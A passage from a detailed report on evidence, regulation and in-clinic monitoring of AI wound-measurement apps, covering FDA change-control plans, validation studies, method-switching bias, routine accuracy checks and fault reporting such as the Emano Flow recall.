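Few wound app developers publish anything this specific, although those who have done the study have all of these figures. If patients will use the app themselves, FDA also wants instructions written at a suitable reading level.

The draft includes plans for monitoring the device after sale. FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k) clearance, but it can require one for a new type of device or a high-risk one.

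### Updating an app without starting again

Developers keep changing their software, and an improved network can produce different measurements from the same photograph. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how developers can agree on changes with the agency in advance. The developer submits a plan containing the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. If FDA accepts the plan as part of the original application, the developer can make those changes without applying again each time.

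For a wound app that needs clearance, the plan might cover new phone models. The developer could promise to photograph 60 ulcers with both an approved phone and the new one, and to support the new phone only if its readings average within 3% of the approved phone's and each reading's error stays below 7%. The app would not run on a phone that failed. The assessment of effects would address, for example, whether different colour processing could hide a pale wound edge. Adding burns to an app for foot ulcers would need a new regulatory application because it would change the product's purpose.

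The pass marks are the most important part of such a plan. Wording such as "We will retrain the network and confirm that performance remains acceptable" would leave the developer free to choose the standard after seeing the results.

Developers who want to build a measuring app on a general-purpose model, like those that estimated burn size from photographs, have less advice to follow. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no requirements. According to Taylor, FDA planned to draft guidance on the subject over the following year.

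### One camera, two sets of public evidence

The MolecuLightDX, the handheld imager that Linden and colleagues tested, shows how much public evidence can vary even for one product. It measures wounds and also makes some bacteria glow under violet light. The FDA cleared it in 2021. According to Innolitics' summary, the evidence for that clearance consisted of bench tests, including tests of the accuracy and variability of wound measurements, with no new clinical data. The summary gives no error figures, so a buyer could not learn from it how large the errors were.

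The company later asked FDA to qualify the camera for measuring wounds in trials of other devices. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification for MolecuLightDX* is far more informative. It describes a study of 27 patients with 33 wounds at two sites. This appears to be the study that Linden and colleagues published, because the numbers of patients, wounds and users match, as does the variation between users, although the average errors differ.

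| Method | Average error, Linden and colleagues | Average error, FDA | 95% confidence interval, FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing by hand on the camera | 7.6% | 8.9% | 6.8% to 11.2% |
| Automatic outline | 6.6% | 8.2% | 5.9% to 11.3% |
| Ruler, length times width | not compared here | 64.0% | 39.0% to 88.9% |

FDA's summary doesn't explain the gap, though the two teams may have combined the repeated readings differently. The confidence intervals matter more than the gap. Both of the camera's averages meet the study's 10% limit, but both intervals extend past 11%, so FDA concluded that the results were too imprecise to show definitively that the camera met the criterion. It qualified the camera anyway, citing the much larger errors in ruler measurements.

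FDA was also more cautious about skin tone than Linden and colleagues, writing that the sample was too small for statistical conclusions about subgroups.

According to the summary, the camera shouldn't be used on wounds that encircle a limb, on wounds longer than 18.5 cm or wider than 13.5 cm, or to assess tunnels under the skin. FDA also notes that the camera's performance on wounds with poorly defined edges is unknown.

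In its summary, FDA mentions a slight tendency to overestimate wound area but doesn't say by how much. It also gives no limits of agreement, no counts of large errors, failed photographs or corrected outlines, and no measure of how much the three experts who traced the reference disagreed. The study didn't follow wounds as they healed, although tracking healing is the reason for using the camera.

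FDA accepted a coefficient of variation of up to 10% between readings. That limit is reasonable for a trial, because random errors largely average out when researchers compare two groups of 100 patients. They don't average out for one patient, and the ulcer claim allows only 7%. A clinic therefore can't treat qualification for trials as proof that a tool is good enough for individual decisions. (The camera itself did better than FDA's limit.)

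FDA cleared some older devices with patient data and others without it. It cleared PictZar, a program for measuring wounds on photographs, without clinical data, according to Innolitics' *PICTZAR Digital Planimetry Software Application 7.0*. The WoundVision Scout, a camera cleared in the same year, was tested on metal shapes and 40 patients' wounds. Innolitics' *Wound Measuring & Monitoring Device* reports that tracing on the Scout's image came within 4% of the true area. Only the metal shapes had a known area, so that figure probably comes from them. Median variation was below 10% both within and between operators, but variation could have been much larger on almost half of the wounds.

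The clearance for WoundVision's Scout covers the camera. Griffa and colleagues found published evidence on wound outlining for that camera but none for the company's phone app. A buyer should check that the product name, hardware and software version in the regulatory file match the product on offer.

### What buyers can find out

Griffa and colleagues searched for documentation on ten apps that supposedly outline wounds automatically. For seven of them, they found no information about the training images, including how many there were. Among the exceptions, the APD Skin Monitoring App was trained mainly on pictures of one volunteer, while the makers of Swift Skin and Wound described training sets of 465,187 and 17,000 labelled images.

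An app's regulatory status did not reliably indicate how much evidence supported it. WoundWiseIQ was registered with FDA, but Griffa and colleagues found no studies validating it, and its maker had not disclosed the algorithm. They found two different EU classes for another app, Clinicgram, and no published research on it. Their scoring system could also mislead, because it gives up to ten points for reliability and other accuracy scores, which depend on the mix of wounds, and only two for the amount of published validation.

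Asking companies directly works somewhat better. *An Overview and Survey of US Food and Drug Administration–Registered Wound Imaging* (2025) identified 14 wound-measuring devices from 13 companies in the exempt camera category. Ten companies answered a questionnaire. The researchers obtained information about accuracy, reliability and sources of error for seven devices, five of which had published studies supporting it. They rounded the accuracy figures in steps of 5% because the companies had used different internal tests and considered some details confidential.

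The survey's conclusion that area may be off by up to 10% therefore doesn't come from a common test, so buyers can't use it to compare products. The researchers also found no established standard for acceptable error in wound measurements. One company declined to take part, partly because there was no uniform way to test accuracy.

Public evidence is often thin even for devices that the FDA has reviewed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023. The public summaries gave a sample size for 47% of them and patient demographics for 4.5%. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 23% of devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to earlier products.

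In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
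| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial mainly measuring outcomes for patients, such as death, serious illness or daily functioning | 3 | 0.2% |

The other 1,354 devices may still have been tested. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in FDA's summaries and an automated search of the medical literature, so they could easily have missed trials that the summaries didn't mention. They also describe all 34 trials as prospective, although their table lists four as retrospective. More than three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, and many had accuracy studies on stored images.

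The study is also only loosely relevant to wound apps. An exempt app has no FDA authorisation, so it wouldn't appear among the 1,357. Most of the trials (28 of 34) mainly measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, which is a serious limitation for a program that recommends treatment, but accuracy is the right thing to test first in an app meant to replace a ruler.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

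A developer needs different studies for different claims, and each kind of study has its own reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should contain. FDA points developers to three: SPIRIT-AI for the protocols of clinical trials, CONSORT-AI for their results, and DECIDE-AI for early tests of decision support in real clinics. GRRAS, a guideline for reliability and agreement studies, suits a simple comparison between an app and a tracing better than any of these. STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict an outcome.

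| Claim | Evidence needed | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Measures ulcer area | Printed shapes, then independent tracings of patients' ulcers, with bias and limits of agreement | GRRAS |
| Detects a real change in area | Repeat readings under clinic conditions and the minimal detectable change, ideally followed by tests on healing ulcers | GRRAS |
| Works on any recent phone | The same patients photographed with many phones | GRRAS |
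| Works equally well on all skin tones | Enough patients in each group to rule out an important gap | GRRAS |
| Identifies patients with an MRD1 below 2.5 mm | The shares of low and normal lids that the app classifies correctly, against an independent examination | STARD-AI |
| Predicts healing by 12 weeks | New patients followed for 12 weeks, comparing predicted with actual healing | TRIPOD+AI |
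| Is safe to try in a clinic | A small live study of errors, corrections and staff behaviour | DECIDE-AI |
| Helps ulcers heal faster | A randomised trial of care with and without the app | SPIRIT-AI, then CONSORT-AI |

Evidence for the claim in one row doesn't support the claims in the rows below it. An app can measure wound area accurately and still fail to improve healing, perhaps because nurses already recognise a stalled wound or because the clinic has no better treatment to offer. Following a reporting guideline doesn't make a tool accurate either, since a paper can report every required detail of a study in which the app failed.

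### How much should regulators require?

One argument for lighter rules is that clinics already measure wounds with rulers, without any trial, even though rulers had an average error of 64% in FDA's summary. If strict rules delay an app with an 8% error, patients keep getting the less accurate measurement. A clinician can also look at a wound and notice when the reading makes no sense, which is harder with a blood test or a risk score.

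Requiring proof of better outcomes would be especially expensive. If better measurement raised the share of ulcers that heal within 12 weeks from 50% to 55%, a randomised trial would need about 3,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A good agreement study needs one or two hundred. Few makers of wound apps could pay for the trial, and they would probably have replaced the software by the time it ended.

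Supporters of heavier rules can reply that a nurse can see where a ruler lies, but an app can use the wrong scale and still display a convincing number. One faulty update can also affect every clinic at once. The US exemption dates from a time when a surgical camera recorded pictures and a person interpreted them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the 510(k) clearance process doesn't require prospective testing on people. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, almost half of them within a year of clearance. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, they want evidence to be required in stages: tests on representative existing data before clearance, studies in working clinics around the time of clearance, and outcome trials at several centres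 afterwards.

There is a strong case for publishing the accuracy of apps that only measure. A developer needs to know a measuring tool's bias, spread and failure rate to sell it responsibly, so disclosing them would take little extra work. The case for outcome trials is weak for these apps and stronger for products that tell clinicians which treatment to choose.

Disclosure alone would still let companies choose easy wounds and flattering statistics. Regulators and wound specialists could prevent much of this by agreeing on a standard test, with the same printed shapes, a minimum share of wounds with faint edges, and a fixed way to count rejected photographs. Buyers could then use the same figures to compare an exempt app with a cleared one.

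## Introducing the tool in a clinic and monitoring it

A validation study tests an app with nurses, phones and patients from outside the clinic that later buys it. That clinic still has to find out whether the app works as well under its own conditions, and whether it keeps working after the next update.

### Before the readings guide care

The clinic should start with a local comparison, which is too small to replace the validation but can reveal a large local fault. Suppose that, according to its label, the app reads 2% higher than a film tracing on average, and the differences for individual ulcers have an SD of about 9%. The clinic's nurses measure 40 ulcers with the app on the clinic's own phones, and a colleague who hasn't seen the readings traces each ulcer on film. If the app works as well here as it did in the study, the average difference will usually be between −1% and +5%. An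 average of +8% would suggest that something differs from the study, perhaps the lighting, the printed cards or where these nurses think a wound ends.

The nurses should also measure the same 40 ulcers with the ruler they use now, so that the clinic knows how much the two methods differ when it switches.

The clinic needs a list of supported phones and tablets, with the model, operating system and app version of each. If the clinic turns off automatic updates, it can try each update on one phone first. Health Technology Wales' *Integrated Digital Wound Care Management Systems to assess and manage people* (2023), a review of systems that photograph and measure wounds, describes a hospital where the app didn't work properly on the wards' tablets at first. Experts also warned the reviewers that internet connections in some Welsh hospitals are unreliable, so an app should be able to store readings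 until it can send them.

Staff training should cover placing the card, finding the wound's edge and dealing with a refused photograph. Each nurse then measures five wound models of known area and uses the app on patients only after getting readings within the limit. Temporary staff need to pass the same test.

For the next eight weeks, the nurses take app readings, but the clinic still bases care on its ruler measurements. This is long enough for every patient who joins in the first four weeks to have two app readings four weeks apart. The nurses record the ruler measurement first, and the people treating the patient don't see the app's reading. Each week, someone outside the treating team should compare the two, in case a wound is getting worse and the ruler measurements don't show it. At the end, the clinic counts the patients for whom the app and ruler measurements fell on opposite sides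 of the healing threshold, and finds out why.

Some wounds will always need manual measurement. Health Technology Wales cites a study in which 24% of the images were unusable. The clinic might have a written rule that nurses measure by hand if the app rejects two photographs, if the wound wraps round the limb or is outside the size range in the claim, or if the patient doesn't want a photograph. Film tracing is a better fallback than length times width, because it measures the same quantity as the app. The nurse should record the method beside every measurement.

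The clinic should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, and name a person with the authority to stop it. Suppose the validation found gross errors in 2% of readings, and the clinic then checks 100 readings and finds six or more. If the error rate were still 2%, that would happen by chance less than one time in fifty, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A trial can also end because the tool doesn't suit the work. Health Innovation Network's *Test and Evaluation Site case report Cornwall Partnership Foundation Trust* (2025) describes two district nursing teams in Cornwall that tried a digital wound system and found that it didn't meet their requirements.

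### When a new method looks like healing

Suppose a nurse measures an ulcer with a ruler and overestimates its area by 30%, then measures it a month later with an accurate app. If the true area is 10 cm² both times, the record shows a fall from 13 cm² to 10 cm², or 23%, even though the wound hasn't changed. The table shows the results for other wounds and for a switch from the app to the ruler.

| True change in area | Ruler first, then app | App first, then ruler |
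|---|---|---|
| Grows by 20% | 8% fall | 56% rise |
| No change | 23% fall | 30% rise |
| Shrinks by 40% | 54% fall | 22% fall |
| Shrinks by 60% | 69% fall | 48% fall |

A growing ulcer can appear to shrink, and an ulcer that has lost only 40% of its area can appear to pass the 53% healing threshold. Using a ruler as the fallback when the app rejects a photograph can also make an ulcer that is healing well seem to have stalled, as the right-hand column shows.

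The size of the jump depends on the clinic's old method. Health Technology Wales cites evidence that length times width can overstate area by up to 43%, so switching to an accurate app could make an unchanged wound appear to shrink by up to 30%. Some clinics multiply the result by 0.73 to correct for this. That slightly overcorrects for an elliptical wound, which would appear to grow by 8% after the switch.

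Depth and volume measurements can change even more when a clinic switches methods. In one study in the Welsh review, the average wound depth was 1.53 cm when measured with a cotton swab and 0.84 cm with a digital system. The average volume was 89 cm³ when staff filled the wounds with saline and 20 cm³ when they used the system. A clinic that switched from saline to the system between two visits could record a wound as more than three-quarters filled in when it had not changed.

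Borst and colleagues repeat the usual advice to use one method when following a wound over time, so a clinic that is changing methods needs an overlap period. New patients start with the app. For at least four weeks, nurses measure existing patients with both methods at every visit, and calculate healing only from two readings taken with the same method. Once a patient has an app reading from four weeks earlier, the nurse can stop using the ruler for that patient. Dividing the old ruler readings by 1.3 is a poor substitute for the overlap period, because the ruler's error varies with the shape of the wound.

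The same problem can distort an audit that compares healing before and after a clinic bought the app. If patients were measured first with a ruler and then with the app, the app will seem to have improved healing.

### Usable, accurate or beneficial

Feasibility, accuracy and benefit to patients need separate evidence, because people can find an app easy to use even if its readings are wrong. Much of the published work on tools in use is about feasibility.

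Nahass and colleagues tested Glorbit, their browser app for eyelid measurement, on 15 volunteers. Every session ran to the end without a crash and took 102 seconds on average. The volunteers rated their confidence in the displayed outputs at 4.9 out of 5. But nobody measured their eyelids by another method, and the team deleted the images after each session, so the study couldn't test whether the outputs were right. A volunteer who sees "3.2 mm" on a screen has no way to judge it. (The team had tested the underlying network's accuracy in earlier work.)

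The 15 successes are also limited evidence of reliability, because one trained operator ran every session on one laptop in a private room. Even under those conditions, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. More usefully, the developers tested the app with bad lighting, undetectable faces and interrupted uploads, and it showed a suitable message and logged the fault each time.

WoundAIssist, the app for patients at home, scored 87 out of 100 for usability in its final test, which counts as excellent. Five patients and five physicians took part, and two of the physicians had helped to develop the app. The participants used it for about ten minutes on printed pictures of artificial wounds. Borst and colleagues acknowledge that this can't show how well patients will manage to use the app on their own wounds, in poor light and over months, and they have started a long-term trial to find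 out.

An earlier test of the same app is a good reason to be wary of ratings. Of 11 patients, six couldn't book an appointment in the app without help, yet in interviews all 11 said they would find it easy.

*Empowering Patients and Caregivers to Use Artificial Intelligence and Computer Vision* (Fraser, 2025) describes a study at two Canadian clinics in which 28 patients or their caregivers photographed chronic wounds at home. They used an iPhone app made by Swift Medical, which employed several of the researchers. They sent a median of 13 photographs per wound, about one every eight days. Some struggled with lighting or with wounds on the back or heel, and some lost interest when healing was slow. The study is decent evidence that selected patients with iPhones can take the photographs, but nobody checked the app's readings of them against a reference.

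The median wound in the study lost 80% of its area. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the wounds would have shrunk anyway, and the researchers had enrolled only people whose wounds were stable. Fraser also proposes a trial with 81 patients per group, assuming that 60% heal under standard care. A group size of 81 fits a comparison of 60% healed with 80% healed, so the calculation seems to treat the median 80% loss of area as if it meant that 80% of patients healed. A trial planned this way could be far too small.

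Health Technology Wales looked at all three kinds of evidence. On accuracy, the reviewers found that area readings were highly repeatable when healthcare staff took them in clinics and hospitals, but depth readings were much less repeatable. They found no validation study in which patients or carers took the photographs at home. One expert suggested that limits of agreement should be within 0.5 cm², but the narrowest limits in the review were −1.0 to 1.3 cm².

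Widespread use of a tool does not show that it is accurate. By July 2023, clinicians had used one system, Minuteful for Wounds, on 42,382 wounds in the UK, but the reviewers found no study of its reliability or validity.

The available evidence didn't show whether these systems improve healing. The maker of Minuteful supplied data from three UK sites, where the share of vascular wounds that closed within 12 weeks rose from 17% soon after adoption to 28% six to eight months later. The share hardly changed for diabetes-related wounds. The sites had no comparison group, and the analysis didn't adjust for differences between patients, so the rise could reflect a different mix of wounds or other improvements in care. Health Technology Wales concluded in November 2023 that the evidence was insufficient to support routine adoption.

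The studies in the review had mixed results for record-keeping. In one, staff recorded wound size at 8% of dressing changes before they had the app and at every dressing change afterwards. But in a UK hospital, the share of referrals with a complete assessment and treatment plan fell from 43% to 32%. An automatic measurement may tempt staff to skip the rest of the form, so a clinic should check whether they do.

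The reviewers also estimated that a device costs about £17 a week and saves a minute per assessment. A nurse on a common NHS pay grade would need to do 22 assessments a week for the time saved to cover the cost. Three UK sites averaged between one and four assessments a week per licence.

An Australian study excluded 41% of the patients it screened because they couldn't use the app. A clinic that relies on patients' own phones needs to offer those who can't use the app an equally good way to have their wounds measured.

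Studies such as ENABLE, which is registered with ANZCTR, the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, may provide better evidence on benefit. ENABLE is designed to test both how well a digital wound platform works and how best to introduce it.

### A weekly photograph of the same target

After the launch, the simplest check uses a printed shape with an area of 10.0 cm². Once a week, and after every update, a nurse photographs it five times with each phone, setting up afresh each time. If single readings have an SD of 0.3 cm², the average of five should stay within three standard errors of the true area:

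10.0 ± 3 × 0.3 ÷ √5 = 10.0 ± 0.4 cm²

Chance alone would take the average outside this range about once in 370 checks. A clinic with ten phones would get a false alarm every eight or nine months, which is tolerable. With limits of two standard errors, it would get one roughly every two weeks, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

If the average is 10.6 cm² after a phone update, something has probably changed, since updates can alter how a phone processes photographs. The nurse should repeat the five photographs, check the print with a ruler and try a phone that hasn't had the update. The clinic should stop using the updated phone until it finds the cause. If a 6% overestimate begins halfway through a patient's treatment, a true 53% fall in area will be measured as 50%.

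The SD should be calculated from readings taken on several days, because photographs taken on one afternoon share the same light. If the app has always measured the target as 10.1 cm², the range should be centred on that value, from 9.7 to 10.5 cm². An eyelid app needs a different target, such as a life-size printed face with a known lid height, if the software accepts it.

The check often misses small changes. If an update adds 3% to every reading, a single weekly check has only about a one in five chance of raising an alarm. Plotting the averages helps, because eight in a row above the usual value would happen by chance only one time in 256.

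### What the target misses

A printed shape is easier to measure than an ulcer because it has a sharp edge on flat white paper, and the nurse photographing it isn't also managing a patient in pain. The app could measure the shape perfectly every week and still miss the pale rims of healing ulcers, do worse on darker skin or make errors when the card is placed carelessly. The clinic therefore needs other checks as well. The figures below are for an invented clinic that takes 200 photographs a month and normally has 5% of them refused.

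| Check | How often | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Printed target, five photographs per phone | Weekly and after every update | Average outside 9.6 to 10.4 cm² |
| Fifty stored wound photographs, measured again | Before every app update | Average area changes by more than 2%, or any wound by more than 15% |
| Twenty randomly chosen readings, with independent film tracings | Monthly | Bias or spread exceeds the limit in the claim, or any gross error |
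| Refused photographs | Monthly | More than 19 refusals |
| Results by phone, nurse and patient group | Every three months | A gap larger than the clinic agreed to accept |

Measuring the stored photographs again shows whether a new version of the app gives different results for them. The printed target is used to detect changes in the camera, which the stored photographs can't reveal. If the target reading has changed but the stored photographs give the same areas as before, the phone is the likely cause.

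Human review should include readings that nobody has questioned, because some errors go unnoticed. The reviewer should trace the wound on film at the same visit, without seeing the app's outline, to avoid relying on it too much. Twenty tracings a month will often miss rare errors, so the clinic should pool results across months. If 2% of readings are grossly wrong, six months of tracings (120 in total) have a 91% chance of including at least one.

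A fall in the number of photographs the app refuses is also worth investigating. The nurses may have become better at taking them, or a new version of the app may have started to accept blurred ones.

Results broken down by patient group should include how often staff correct the wound outline. Health Technology Wales notes reports from Singapore that outlines of wounds on darker skin were more likely to need manual adjustment. For those patients, the average error could stay stable even as nurses did more work to correct the outlines.

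### Reporting a wrong reading

When staff find a wrong reading, they should first measure the wound again and tell whoever is treating the patient. They should then save the original photograph, the outline, the reading, the phone model and the software versions, and look for other patients with readings from the same phone or version. The clinic should report the fault through its own incident system and to the manufacturer, which may be the only one able to see that several clinics have the same problem.

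Serious cases also go to the regulator. According to RecallCheck, a recall-tracking site, US healthcare facilities must report deaths and serious injuries related to a device, and patients can report problems voluntarily through FDA's MedWatch service. In England and Wales, staff and patients can use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. An incorrect area measurement that a nurse catches in time may not meet any legal threshold for reporting, but a voluntary report can still warn other clinics.

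Manufacturers must notify FDA of certain corrections and removals. FDA's public recall records show how measuring software can fail, and the clearest cases involve apps that measure urine flow by sound.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Emano Flow* (2026) describes one such fault. From 22 March to 29 May 2026, the smartphone app recorded sound at 48,000 samples a second, although the company had trained its model on recordings at 44,100. The mismatch biased the results, usually making flow and volume readings too high. Regular checks against a measured volume of water might have exposed the fault much sooner.

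The company fixed the software on 29 May and emailed customers on 10 June. It asked them to review the corrected results, starting with patients whose readings had influenced a clinical decision, and to replace any downloaded reports. A wound clinic can prepare for a similar notice by keeping its original photographs, so the manufacturer can measure them again, and by recording which readings affected treatment.

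A phone's own features can make readings wrong even when the app's calculations are correct. In a 2022 recall of another urine-flow app, FDA recorded that iPhones could automatically process the sound when people used Live Listen with hearing aids or AirPods, which made the readings too low. In 2025, FDA listed a recall of medical image software that could report an area as smaller than it really was. The company told users to stop using that measuring function.

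An empty search result is weak evidence that an app is safe. FDA lists only one adverse event report for urine-flow meters, even though a fault affected Emano Flow, a product with 685 units in commerce. Users can't report errors they don't notice. A clinic should search by the app's name, manufacturer and device category, since a fault in a similar product may be worth testing for. AccessGUDID lists wound apps under "Wound management image-analysis software".
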